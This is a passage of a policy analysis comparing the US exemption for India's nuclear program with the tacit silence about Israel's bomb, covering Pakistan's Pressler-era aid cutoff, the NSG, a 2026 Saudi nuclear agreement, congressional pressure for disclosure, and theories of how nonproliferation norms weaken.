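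Pakistan also had other reasons to build more warheads. It planned its third plutonium reactor at Khushab before the deal, according to Perkovich's *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* (2010). It also feared that India's larger army might launch a quick conventional attack, and developed small battlefield nuclear weapons. The exemption gave Pakistani planners a further argument for building, since they had to allow for what India could do with its uranium. It is hard to say how many of the extra warheads Pakistan would have built without the exemption.

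The exemption's influence is clearer in the stalled effort to negotiate a treaty banning the production of bomb material. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, agreed in May 2009 to start negotiations. Pakistan went along at first, then blocked the work, and negotiations had still not begun more than a decade later. Pakistan's diplomats cited India's exemption as one reason, arguing that a ban would lock in India's advantage after foreign suppliers had helped to enlarge it.

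Perkovich had predicted that Pakistan might hold out partly to punish the United States, even though a ban would also have stopped India from using its freed uranium for bombs. But Pakistan had objected since the 1990s, well before the exemption, that any treaty should cover existing stocks, because India's were larger. The Conference had produced no treaty since 1996, and Pakistan was not responsible for most of that failure. The Bush administration had opposed a treaty with verification, while India insisted on verification. The exemption hardened Pakistan's position and gave it a respectable public reason, but a treaty was already a long way off.

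### Reactors for Pakistan and a seat for India

Einhorn expected other suppliers to copy the United States by favoring their own friends. In a 2005 article carried by Outlook India, he wrote that Russia was likely to favor Iran and China to favor Pakistan. In *Faulty Promises*, Perkovich (2005) also warned that China might use its place in the NSG to win favors for its partners.

China had contracted to build two reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan, before it joined the NSG in 2004. It then built two more there, which began operating in 2016 and 2017. China said an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. Two much larger Chinese reactors near Karachi followed in 2021 and 2022, and work on a fifth at Chashma began in 2024. All the completed reactors are under IAEA inspection, but the NSG never gave Pakistan a waiver.

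The prediction about China was therefore right, though the exemption may not be the main cause. China had been helping Pakistan for decades and had given it a tested bomb design, as Perkovich noted. It might well have sold the reactors anyway. But the exemption weakened the objections to the sale. American officials could hardly insist that China follow the rule against selling to holdouts when they had just persuaded 44 other governments to set it aside for India. Einhorn saw signs of a similar effect in Russia even before the waiver. In 2005 Russia said that NSG rules prevented it from supplying fuel to India's Tarapur reactors. The next year it sent a large shipment under the safety exception, over the objections of most NSG members.

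Einhorn was wrong about Iran. Russia finished a power reactor there, but the sale needed no exception because Iran is an NPT member and must accept comprehensive safeguards. He also doubted that the NSG would tighten its rules while making an exception to one of them, but in 2011 it agreed on stricter terms for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

India then wanted to join the NSG. President Obama endorsed the idea in 2010, and India applied in May 2016. Pakistan applied within days. Ghoshroy had predicted that February that China would use the consensus rule to demand Pakistan's admission in exchange for India's. China instead asked for general criteria covering every applicant outside the NPT, which had much the same effect. Several other members also wanted to decide how to treat such applicants before they considered India. Neither India nor Pakistan had joined by 2025.

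Einhorn had proposed general criteria eleven years earlier in *Limiting the Damage*, published in The National Interest. Any state outside the NPT on a chosen date would be able to buy reactors and fuel if it met six conditions, including an end to nuclear tests and to the production of bomb material. The date would exclude North Korea, so that no state could qualify by leaving the treaty. Perkovich later suggested that the NSG write criteria with Pakistan in mind. These could be no stricter than what India would have met before its own exemption, or they would look unfair.

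The NSG did not try to set general criteria until after India's waiver. In December 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chairman of the group, circulated nine draft commitments for applicants outside the treaty. One asked a newly admitted holdout not to block the next. Critics thought the list asked for little more than India had already promised in 2008, and the members did not adopt it. Governments that wanted general criteria should have written them before the waiver, because afterwards India could already buy reactors and uranium, and the NSG had little left to offer it in exchange for tougher promises.

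### New nuclear states and Iran

Gallucci made the most serious prediction, that more countries would seek the bomb, and so far it has failed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *A Realist Case for Conditioning the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* named Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Egypt as states that might start developing the means to make bomb material. None of them has built a bomb or left the NPT. North Korea held its first test in October 2006, but its program began long before the deal.

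That chain of events was never likely. A government thinking about a bomb in 2008 could see that India had spent 34 years under a nuclear embargo, had never signed the treaty, and was large enough for the United States to want as a partner against China. Few others could hope for the same treatment. The center's paper itself said that the North Korean and Iranian programs would matter more to the countries it named.

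Smaller effects are easier to find. Perkovich reports that at least one state with nuclear ambitions put off an Additional Protocol because the deal had dismayed its leaders, though he relies on a single official and does not name the state. He also describes a July 2008 conversation with a North Korean diplomat who wanted a promised power plant to start working before his country disarmed. When the diplomat was told that this would break the basic rules, he answered, "You did it for India." North Korea would have asked for the plant anyway, but the exemption gave it a precedent to cite.

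Iran had made the same argument within two weeks of the 2005 announcement, when an official complained that the United States refused nuclear technology to a treaty member while offering it to a country outside the treaty. The American negotiator, Nicholas Burns, replied the following spring that he was proud of the double standard, because India was a peaceful democracy that followed the rules. Einhorn thought Iran's argument was flawed but would appeal to developing countries and weaken the pressure on Tehran.

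India's exemption did not obviously weaken the pressure on Iran. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran four times between 2006 and 2010, with Russia and China voting in favor, and Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018 for reasons unrelated to India.

The deal helped in one respect, by bringing an important developing country to the American side in the dispute over Iran. India had been reluctant to criticize Iran, which it hoped would supply it with energy. But in September 2005, after members of Congress warned that the nuclear deal was at risk, India voted at the IAEA to find Iran in breach of its obligations, as Einhorn recounts in The National Interest.

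### Is the Saudi agreement a sequel?

In July 2026 the United States announced a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could lead to uranium enrichment there (de Guzman, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The agreement went to Congress in August for a 90-day review (Parks, *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress*, 2026). At the start of December, AGSI expected it to come into force later that month, although the next Congress could still obstruct it (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

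The proposed agreement resembles India's deal in some ways. An American president has again relaxed a nonproliferation standard for a friendly government. In a March letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, twelve lawmakers objected that the agreement would not require an Additional Protocol, would use a special bilateral safeguards agreement instead, and appeared to allow both enrichment and reprocessing (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). They feared that other countries would want tailored terms too. Rubio had agreed with them as a senator, when he and Markey introduced a bill to require much stricter terms.

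But Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT and must already accept comprehensive safeguards, so it needs neither a waiver from the NSG nor a vote of approval from Congress. The United States set aside a legal requirement for India, while for Saudi Arabia it is dropping its demands for a ban on enrichment and for the Additional Protocol, neither of which the Atomic Energy Act requires.

The Saudi deal also seems to have causes separate from India's exemption. Both the Trump and Biden administrations spent years on the talks. Al-Monitor's *Why US-Saudi nuclear deal could encounter hurdles in Congress* (2026) points to Saudi Arabia's stated interest in a bomb if Iran gets one, and to its ties with China. Both give Washington reason to worry about the deal, but also reason to want American companies and inspectors in the country. The lawmakers' letter does not mention India, though the lawmakers were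 looking for dangerous precedents. At most, India's exemption made it a little more normal for a president to give a friendly country special terms.

### What India gave in return

Against all this stand the promises India made in return, many of which only restated existing policy:

| Claimed gain | Before July 2005 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More reactors under inspection | Four in operation, plus two that Russia was building | Eight more by the end of 2014 |
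| Additional Protocol | None | In force from 25 July 2014, for civil facilities only |
| Stronger export controls | A UN duty since 2004; India was already planning to follow the suppliers' guidelines | India joined the missile export group in 2016 |
| No spread of enrichment or reprocessing technology | Existing practice | Now a formal pledge |
| No nuclear tests | A moratorium since 1998 | No test since |

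Only the inspections and the protocol were clearly new. Einhorn welcomed the inspection of eight reactors as a gesture but called the percentage under inspection strategically meaningless, because India could make all the plutonium it wanted elsewhere. He was right that inspections do not cap the arsenal, but they do stop India from using those eight reactors or their fuel for weapons.

The Additional Protocol is less useful. World Politics Review's *India's Latest IAEA Deal Too Little, Too Late to Undo NPT Damage* called India's ratification a marginal step. In most countries the protocol helps inspectors look for secret weapons work, but India's weapons program is public knowledge, and inspectors have no right to visit it. India's version also requires less than the standard one and mostly covers export reporting.

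Perkovich objected in 2005 to rewarding India for export controls it was already obliged to have. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted the year before, required every state to keep nuclear technology from terrorists and smugglers. Supporters replied that a country with a stake in the system is more likely to enforce its rules. India has kept its pledge not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it was not spreading that technology before the deal either, so its record is weak evidence for the deal.

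### Which predictions held

China did sell reactors to Pakistan, and Pakistan did block the production ban. The exemption gave both countries an excuse and probably some of their motive, but both also had older reasons. India's arsenal kept growing at its old pace and Pakistan's grew quickly for about a decade, but neither increase can be confidently traced to imported uranium. The predictions that more states would seek the bomb and that Iran would escape pressure have either failed or come true only in speeches rather than in actions.

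The exemption most clearly harmed the rule that a country must accept inspection of all its nuclear work before it can buy reactors. Before 2008, suppliers could apply that rule to any holdout. Afterwards they had to explain why India was different, and China felt free to make an exception for Pakistan. Perkovich came closest to forecasting the result in September 2005, when he expected the deal to do less lasting good than its supporters promised and less lasting harm than its critics feared.

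## How durable is each arrangement?

For about ten years Pakistan had an arrangement with the United States that resembled Israel's. President Carter suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979 under the Symington amendment because Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed to supply the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. Within weeks Carter's secretary of defense told Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for now, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

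The Reagan administration then got Congress to waive the Symington amendment for Pakistan for five years, but aid would still stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. The rest of the bargain was private. General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, wrote to Reagan in November 1984 that his country would "do nothing to embarrass your Administration". Later that month Senator John Glenn told Pakistani officials that they were doing what Israel had done, developing weapons but "stopping short of testing". Both documents appear in Burr (2015), *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*.

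### Why Pakistan's arrangement ended

American officials had known since at least 1982 that Zia was breaking his promises. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront him. Walters concluded that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met.

In 1985 Glenn and others in Congress wanted to make further aid depend on the president certifying that Pakistan neither had nor was developing a nuclear weapon. Reagan could hardly have signed such a certification. The White House backed a weaker version, named after Senator Larry Pressler, which left out "developing". Under the Pressler amendment, the president had to certify every year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one (OpenJurist, *22 USC 2375*).

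Pressler described the amendment in The Christian Science Monitor's *Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program* as a compromise, because a drastic cut in aid would have hurt both countries while Soviet troops stood on Pakistan's border. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* calls the wording "ingenious" and also reads it as favoring continued aid. But the amendment changed what happened if a president did nothing. Aid to Israel continues unless a president determines against it, whereas under the amendment aid to Pakistan stopped unless the president signed a statement of fact each year. The president could waive the Symington ban by finding that aid was in the national interest, but the Pressler amendment had no such waiver.

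This gave officials a reason not to learn too much. According to the Wilson Center, members of the Reagan administration feared that if the Pakistanis told them the truth about the program, the president could no longer certify.

They came close to that point in 1987. In July customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to cut off aid under another law, the Solarz amendment, which penalized illegal nuclear purchases in the United States. A few weeks later Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 percent, although Zia had accepted a limit of 5 percent. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) recounts that Zia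 laughed this off and said the Americans would have to take his word.

On 17 December Reagan nevertheless told Congress that he had "concluded that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device", according to the summary of Reagan (1987), *Letter, President Reagan to Speaker of the House, Enclosing Presidential Determination*. On a generous reading of "possess", a country could have the uranium and the design for a bomb without possessing one. Congress had let the Symington waiver lapse that autumn, and it renewed the waiver for only two and a half years instead of the six that Reagan wanted.

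The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush signed one more Pressler certification that October (Bush (1989), *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*), although officials believed Pakistan had probably crossed some of the limits earlier administrations had set. In March 1990 he waived the Symington ban for another year (Bush (1990), *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act*). But in October 1990 he did not sign the Pressler certification, and most economic and military aid stopped. Pakistan had ordered 28 F-16 fighters that were still undelivered five years later, as Pressler reminded the Senate (Congressional Record (1995)).

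Bush could have kept waiving the Symington amendment, but the law that ended the arrangement had no waiver. He had also lost his best reason for stretching the facts, and doing so had become harder. In later talks, summarized in the British government file *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8*, Pakistan told the American official Reginald Bartholomew that it had stopped making highly enriched uranium and turning it into metal. For domestic political reasons, it would not destroy the bomb cores it already had. Bartholomew answered that no president could certify Pakistan while it kept them.

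Historians cannot easily separate these causes. But Reagan signed the certification in 1987 despite strong evidence against it, while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, and Bush would probably have found a way to sign again in 1990 if they had still been there.

The cutoff did not make Pakistan give up its bomb. Congress later allowed exceptions for purposes such as counternarcotics and peacekeeping. In 1999 it let the president waive the Pressler amendment altogether.

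### The challenge to silence in 2026

Israel's arrangement has a large advantage over Pakistan's because no American law requires a president to certify anything about Israel. Ten presidents have now kept the arrangement going, but it depends only on each president's willingness to do so, because the presidential letters Israel has collected since the 1990s are secret and a president could end the silence about Israel's bomb in one sentence.

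The war with Iran produced the first serious attempt to make a president do that. In March 2026 Iranian missiles hit the towns of Dimona and Arad, near Israel's main nuclear site. On 25 March Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, to describe Israel's nuclear capability. DiNanno said he could not comment.

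On 4 May Castro and 29 other House Democrats sent Secretary of State Marco Rubio a letter with eleven questions (Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro, 2026). Most are about the weapons, including how many Israel has, what Dimona produces, what would lead Israel to use them, and whether Israel has promised not to use them in this war. The last three are about the official silence, including who ordered it and which officials it binds. The signers asked for answers by 18 May.

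The official position has become odd. The letter quotes a 1974 estimate by American intelligence agencies that Israel "already has produced nuclear weapons". The American government declassified the estimate in 2008, but its officials would not confirm it in 2026. Outsiders can also see more than they could in 1969. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* reports that commercial satellite images show substantial building work at Dimona, though its purpose is unconfirmed.

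The historian Avner Cohen said of the House Democrats' letter that "people did not dare do" this before (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Some House Democrats press Trump to break silence on Israel's nuclear arsenal*). *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026) also called it a rare congressional challenge.

The State Department replied, "We refer you to the Government of Israel for your questions about Israel's capabilities." Castro called this bizarre in *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*. He had asked what the American government knew and what it forbade its own officials to say, and Israel could not answer either question on Washington's behalf.

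Castro asked Rubio about this in person at a hearing on 3 June. Rubio said that Israel had never acknowledged a nuclear program, but that "if we're speaking frankly" most of the world "assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons. He added that American officials did not acknowledge it either, which he called a "feature of our foreign policy" (DeCamp, 2026, *Rubio: 'Most of the World Assesses' That Israel Has Nuclear Weapons*). He said Castro's concerns were fair and offered to say more in a classified session.

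Rubio was unusually frank about the policy of silence, but he kept to it. He reported the world's opinion rather than his government's, so the official American position did not change. By late November, Castro still had no answer that satisfied him. Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* reported that Castro told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz he would keep trying in the next Congress, including with the tools available to the majority. His party takes control of the House in January 2027.

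A House majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but the executive can keep giving classified answers. Castro's stronger option would be a law like Pressler's, making aid to Israel depend on the president certifying each year that Israel has no nuclear weapons. A president would then have to certify something that almost nobody believes or stop the aid. Even a milder law requiring the executive to report on Israel's arsenal would make silence illegal. Castro has not proposed either law, and Trump could veto both.

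Political support for the silence has still weakened. In April 2026, a record 40 Democratic senators voted to block weapons transfers to Israel. The Pew Research Center found that 80 percent of Democrats viewed Israel unfavorably, up from 53 percent in 2022. Pakistan lost its protection soon after the end of the one war that had made it valuable to Washington. Israel has much broader support there than Pakistan ever had, so a similar sudden collapse is unlikely. It seems more plausible that one party's presidents will gradually stop thinking the silence is worth defending.

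### The arguments over disclosure

Castro's main argument is that American forces are fighting a war beside Israel, yet their own government may not understand when Israel would use nuclear weapons. Some officials in the Trump administration share the worry. One told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, of "a low boil of unease" about what might drive Israel to use a nuclear weapon. Officials had often discussed whether Israel would do so if missiles overwhelmed its air defenses and killed very large numbers of civilians.

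But those officials were already discussing it in private. They don't know Israel's intentions, and they would not learn them from an American announcement that Israel has the bomb. Castro partly accepts this, since he would take some answers in a classified setting, but he insists that the program's existence "should not" stay secret from the world. His public case therefore rests more on credibility, because the United States talks openly about every other country's nuclear weapons while asking Iran and Saudi Arabia to limit their nuclear activities.

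Richard Lawless (a former CIA officer and Pentagon official), William Burr (of the National Security Archive) and Henry Sokolski (who directs the research center NPEC) made a broader case in a February 2024 article that NPEC republished. They argued that silence about Israel's bomb once had a purpose, because open talk of it might have led the Soviet Union to help Egypt or Syria get one. But the Soviet Union was gone, they wrote, and Israeli politicians were speaking openly about using nuclear weapons in Gaza.

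They also complained that secrecy prevents useful planning, and they wanted American and Israeli officials to work together through scenarios like the one in a war game that Sokolski's center had recently run. In that game, Israel fired 51 nuclear weapons at Iran in two strikes, and Iran fired one back. None of the players could say whether the strikes would destroy Iran's buried facilities or draw in Russia and the United States. The need for joint planning is a good reason for the two governments to be candid with each other, but they could do this in private.

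Their best examples involve censorship. The Pentagon made Lawless remove references to Israel's program from a book that the CIA's reviewers had already approved. It also blacked out mentions of the program in a sixty-year-old memorandum written before Israel had built a weapon. Neither deletion could have hidden much from a foreign government.

Avner Cohen and the physicist Marvin Miller argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that ambiguity was no longer useful and that Israel should itself acknowledge its bomb. Israel has shown little interest. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association says the Israeli government strongly opposes any change because nonrecognition lets it keep attention on other countries' nuclear work.

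The case against disclosure is that other countries would feel they had to respond. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026) that an Israeli announcement might increase pressure on others in the region to follow, and warned of "a runaway nuclear arms race". Confirmation by an American official would challenge Arab governments less than an Israeli announcement, especially if Israel still refused to comment.

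The record gives Kroenig limited support. Vanunu's photographs and Olmert's slip did not start a nuclear arms race. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2023 that his country would have to get a bomb if Iran got one, which makes Iran's program the trigger, not Israel's. But a formal statement would be harder to ignore than a leak, and one made during a war with Iran might well look like a threat to use the weapons. The case for disclosure would be stronger after the fighting.

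### A Hyde Act for Israel?

In their letter, Castro and his colleagues anticipated a legal objection. They noted that Congress had exempted India through the Hyde Act and that presidents had used waivers for Pakistan. They offered to help "through legislative action" if disclosing Israel's capability would "implicate U.S. laws concerning nonproliferation". The letter contains no draft bill, so this is an offer to negotiate.

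How much legislation Israel would need depends on what the United States disclosed. A bare statement that Israel has nuclear weapons would not stop aid, because the Symington and Glenn amendments apply to transfers and explosions rather than possession. In December 2006, Robert Gates told the Senate under oath that Iran was surrounded by nuclear powers, including "the Israelis to the west", and aid continued. This was only a partial test, because Gates was still the nominee for secretary of defense and did not yet speak for the government.

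Some of Castro's other questions are riskier to answer. Castro asks in the letter whether Israel can enrich uranium and to what level. An honest answer could lead to questions about equipment purchases and the 1979 flash, which presidents have avoided by staying silent.

Pakistan is a better model for this than India, because the Hyde Act opened nuclear trade, which is not what Israel would lose. The section of law that contains the Pressler amendment also lets the president waive the Symington ban for Pakistan, in the national interest, for anything that happened before a 1994 law took effect. Congress could copy that clause for Israel, with a later date.

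The bill, which might be a page long, would need a second clause for explosions. The 1999 law for India and Pakistan also has wording for this. According to the Congressional Research Service (1999), that law allows waivers of both the enrichment and the explosion penalties, but the waivers lapse if the country tests again. The president's authority has no time limit, according to PolicyArchive's copy of the same report. With a similar law for Israel, a president could answer Castro's questions without putting aid at risk.

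A true equivalent of the Hyde Act would go much further, letting American companies sell Israel reactors without comprehensive safeguards. It would have no effect abroad unless the NSG agreed to a waiver by consensus, and Turkey, an NSG member and one of Israel's harshest critics, could block that alone. India could offer to open eight more reactors to inspection, but Israel has no nuclear power stations to offer.

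Even the one-page version would be hard to pass. Members of Congress would have to vote openly to excuse conduct that the administration says it cannot discuss. The bill would not have to mention nuclear weapons, since the Symington amendment concerns enrichment equipment, but everyone would take it as an admission that Israel has them, so Congress would have to pass it just before the disclosure or at the same time. Some members would want something in return, as they did from India, perhaps a formal promise not to test. Members who want to end aid to Israel would see little reason to protect it.

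The largest obstacle to a legal exemption for Israel is that Israel, unlike India, has not asked for one. It already receives American aid and diplomatic protection, so a new law would only insure it against losing them. Its government might want that insurance if disclosure were about to happen anyway.

U.S. aid could also become a weaker reason for Israel's silence. On 3 November 2026, Trump said the United States might end its nearly $4 billion a year in military aid because Israel no longer needed it, according to CNN. The Symington amendment would then have no aid to cut off. The Glenn amendment could still stop arms sales after a finding that Israel had tested a bomb, and the diplomatic reasons for silence would remain. But Israel would lose much less by acknowledging its bomb.

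Israel could move from tacit tolerance to a formal exemption if Israel, the US president and Congress all wanted that. India cannot go back to tacit tolerance, because its nuclear tests and the US statute that names it are public.

### Could India lose its exemption?

India's exemption has already survived a transfer of power to its opponents. Singh's party lost power in 2014 to the Bharatiya Janata Party, which had voted against him in the 2008 confidence vote. The new government brought the Additional Protocol into force within about two months, applied to join the NSG, and in 2025 rewrote the liability law to attract reactor builders. Obama, Trump and Biden all kept the agreement. A party that takes power after a public bargain like this one inherits its benefits as well as its terms, and can take credit for whatever it builds with them.

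The NSG waiver has no end date, and the group's members could withdraw it only by consensus. The consensus rule, which nearly blocked the waiver in 2008, now protects it. Although the United States led the effort to open nuclear trade with India, it can no longer end that trade alone. Congress could repeal the Hyde Act by an ordinary law, but that would close only the American market, and American companies have sold India far less than Russian ones have.

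Any supplier that lost confidence in India could still stop issuing licenses. India's main protection is the number of suppliers it now has.

A nuclear test is the likeliest cause of a real break. India has not tested since 1998, but it has never given up the right to, and a Chinese or Pakistani test would put its government under pressure to respond. The consequences would come from several places at once:

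| Rule | Effect of an Indian test | Who could soften it |
|---|---|---|
| Glenn amendment | Ends most aid, arms sales, government credit and bank loans to the government; the 1999 waiver lapses | Congress, after one short delay by the president |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 129 | Stops American nuclear exports | The president, unless Congress passes a joint resolution over a veto |
| Hyde Act | Its exemption lapses | The president, through older waivers that Congress can contest |
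| 123 agreement | Lets the United States end cooperation, after consultations, and ask for its supplies back | The president |
| NSG waiver | Requires a meeting if any member asks for one | Any member, by refusing to join a collective cutoff |

American penalties for a nuclear test begin with a presidential determination, for India as for Israel. If India tested again, a president could not plausibly avoid making one, because India announced its 1998 tests and would have little reason to hide another. The debate in Washington would be about how quickly to lift the penalties.

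The nuclear penalties would hurt India less than the military ones. India has no American-built reactors running, so there is little the United States could take back. But India has bought more than $20 billion worth of American arms, and the Glenn amendment would stop further sales until Congress agreed to resume them. Congress might agree quickly. Five months after the 1998 tests, it allowed a one-year waiver of the economic sanctions, and a year later it allowed a broader waiver that could cover arms sales. India mattered much less to American plans for dealing with China then.

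Other suppliers would make their own decisions, and the governments that said in 2008 that a test should end trade are not India's main sources of fuel. India could also draw on any fuel it had stored, and the reactors at Kudankulam would probably keep running whatever Washington decided, because Russia has promised continued supply.

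## Which route did more damage to nonproliferation norms?

A norm is a shared expectation about what states ought to do. It can weaken while the written rule stays the same, and survive a breach that everyone condemns. Three norms matter here: that countries should not build nuclear weapons, that suppliers should not sell reactors to a country that keeps part of its nuclear work from inspectors, and that governments enforcing these rules should apply them to friends as well as enemies.

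### Two arguments about secrecy

Someone who thinks silence did less harm could argue as follows:

1. Israel was going to keep its bomb whatever the United States did.
2. Governments obey a rule partly because they believe most others do, and partly because they expect disgrace if they break it.
3. An unconfirmed breach does less to change those beliefs than an announced one.
4. Israel claims no right to nuclear weapons and the United States has never granted it one, so no other government can cite a precedent.
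5. The rule therefore stays as written, and fewer governments follow Israel's example than if its bomb were official.

Someone who prefers an open exemption could reply:

1. India was going to keep its bomb too.
2. Governments find out about any exception that matters to them, whether or not anyone confirms it.
3. A government that grants an exception openly has to give reasons for it and can ask for limits in return.
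4. A government that grants one silently cannot ask for public limits on weapons it refuses to mention, and it has to keep its own officials from applying the law.
5. Other governments then accuse it of hypocrisy. In time they may stop arguing about how to apply the rule and start rejecting the rule.
6. The open exception therefore does less harm in the long run.

The main disagreements are over how much secrecy really hides and whether governments use the chance to set limits.

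### How much secrecy can hide

The best-developed case for secrecy is a theory of when publicity backfires. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2014) started from research on crime and drug use suggesting that people can become more likely to break a rule when they learn that others are breaking it. They argued that exposing one country's bomb could lead other countries to seek their own, because governments might become pessimistic about how many others obey the rule or because a neighbor might feel threatened.

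Their model has three countries. The first may secretly break the rule, and the second, an enforcer, finds out if it does. The third cannot see the breach for itself and has to decide whether to build a bomb too. The enforcer does best to publicize the breach if that would make the first country stop, or if nobody is likely to copy it. It does best to hide the breach if the program is irreversible and others would respond to the news by building their own bombs.

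One inequality captures the third country's choice. Let *g* be what it would gain from a bomb if the first country had none, *d* the extra value of a bomb if the first country has one, and *c* the value it places on upholding the rule. Let *p* be its own estimate of the probability that the first country has a bomb. It builds one if:

*g* + *p* × *d* > *c*

Exposure raises *p* to 1. Hiding the first bomb therefore prevents a second only if *c* is between *g* + *p* × *d* and *g* + *d*. Secrecy makes no difference to a country that would build a bomb anyway, or to one that would abstain even if it were certain the first bomb existed.

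For Israel, this suggests that silence was most useful early on. Newspapers reported on Israel's bomb in 1970 and Vanunu's photographs appeared in 1986, so *p* has been close to 1 in Arab capitals for most of the arrangement's history. Most Arab governments still did not try to build a bomb, either because they lacked the means or because they had reasons to abstain that did not depend on doubt about Israel. The model leaves out one benefit of silence. Leaders who privately know about a neighbor's bomb can more easily do nothing if they don't have to discuss it in public.

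Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on 13 nuclear programs that American intelligence knew about before their owners had openly demonstrated a weapon. Declassified documents showed that American officials hid what they knew about five, those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each case officials doubted that publicity would stop the program and feared that other countries would react. American officials publicized the other eight. They expected Taiwan and South Korea to give way under pressure, for example, and saw little risk that the Brazilian and Argentine programs would set off others.

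This is good evidence of why officials kept quiet, but weaker evidence that they were right to. A 1975 CIA analysis, for instance, favored ambiguity because other countries would then react to suspicion instead of certainty. That was a forecast, and nobody tested it by exposing Israel's program.

Carnegie and Carson judged that hiding Israel's program worked, with no major leaks until the 1980s and minimal damage to the NPT. On leaks, they overlooked the newspaper reports of 1970. Their judgment about the NPT is reasonable for the treaty's early decades, but most of the damage to treaty diplomacy came after 1995.

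The theory also explains little about India's exemption. It groups India with Israel because of how American officials handled India's program while it was still ambiguous. After India's 1998 tests there was nothing left to hide, and the United States had to choose between punishing India, leaving it alone and exempting it.

Hiding breaches also makes the enforcer less credible. Once governments learn that the United States sometimes keeps quiet about a bomb, they are less reassured when it says nothing about another country. In the inequality, *p* goes up for every country that Washington has not accused, including those with no program.

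Kaplow (2014) argued that when each state's willingness to comply with an agreement depends on what the others do, states should be less likely to cheat after a long record with few violations and more likely to cheat if there is evidence of widespread cheating. But neither Israel nor India joined the NPT, so their bombs are not evidence that its members are cheating.

### When an open breach helps

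A public breach gives governments a chance to repair the rules. Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021), in *NPT as an antifragile system*, argued that the treaty has often improved under stress. They studied the reactions to India's 1974 explosion and to the 1991 discovery that Iraq, an NPT member, had a secret weapons program.

India's test led to the NSG and to the Symington and Glenn amendments. It also brought new members into the Nonproliferation Treaty. The United States led Italy and Japan to believe that their nuclear supplies depended on ratifying the treaty, and Canada explicitly made ratification a condition for supplying uranium to Italy and reactors to South Korea. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol so that inspectors could look for facilities a country had not declared.

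Smetana and O'Mahoney's two cases both ended well, so they cannot show how often breaches help. North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 would have been a harder test. Smetana and O'Mahoney also accept that a system can take only so much stress at once and needs time to recover. But their examples show a drawback of keeping silent about Israel's bomb. Because no government officially knew about it, none had to propose a new rule in response.

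They also suggest that a system has adapted well if it adds features that serve its original goals or gains members, and has been damaged if it settles for less ambitious goals or loses members. By this standard, the system clearly adapted well to India's 1974 test, because governments condemned India and wrote new rules. The 2008 waiver does badly, because it lowered what suppliers asked of India by excusing it from the most important of those rules. However, the NSG's tighter 2011 rules on enrichment and reprocessing point the other way.

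*How Resilient is the Non-proliferation Norm?* (Hultman, Andersson Sundén and Norris, 2026) cites research that found norms decay when states challenge them and violations go unpunished. Israel has escaped punishment, but it doesn't openly challenge the norm. India challenged it openly in 1974 and 1998 and was penalized both times, but the waiver later ended most of the penalties. On this theory, India's exemption looks more damaging to the norm than silence about Israel.

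However, India was by then challenging the norm much less. Sullivan de Estrada's *India and Security Norms in the Liberal International Order* describes how India increasingly presented itself as a responsible and restrained nuclear power after its 1998 tests. The exemption excused India's bomb, but it also rewarded that restraint.

### When complaints turn into rejection

Governments can dispute a norm's application (whether it covers a particular case and what it requires there) or its validity (whether it should bind anyone at all). In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) compared disputes over two norms and argued that disputes over application usually strengthen a norm by clarifying it, while disputes over validity tend to weaken it.

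In 2005 UN members endorsed the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other countries should step in when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. In 2008 France's foreign minister wanted to apply it to Myanmar, whose military rulers had refused foreign help after a cyclone. Other governments disagreed, and they established that the principle did not generally cover natural disasters without having to reject the principle itself.

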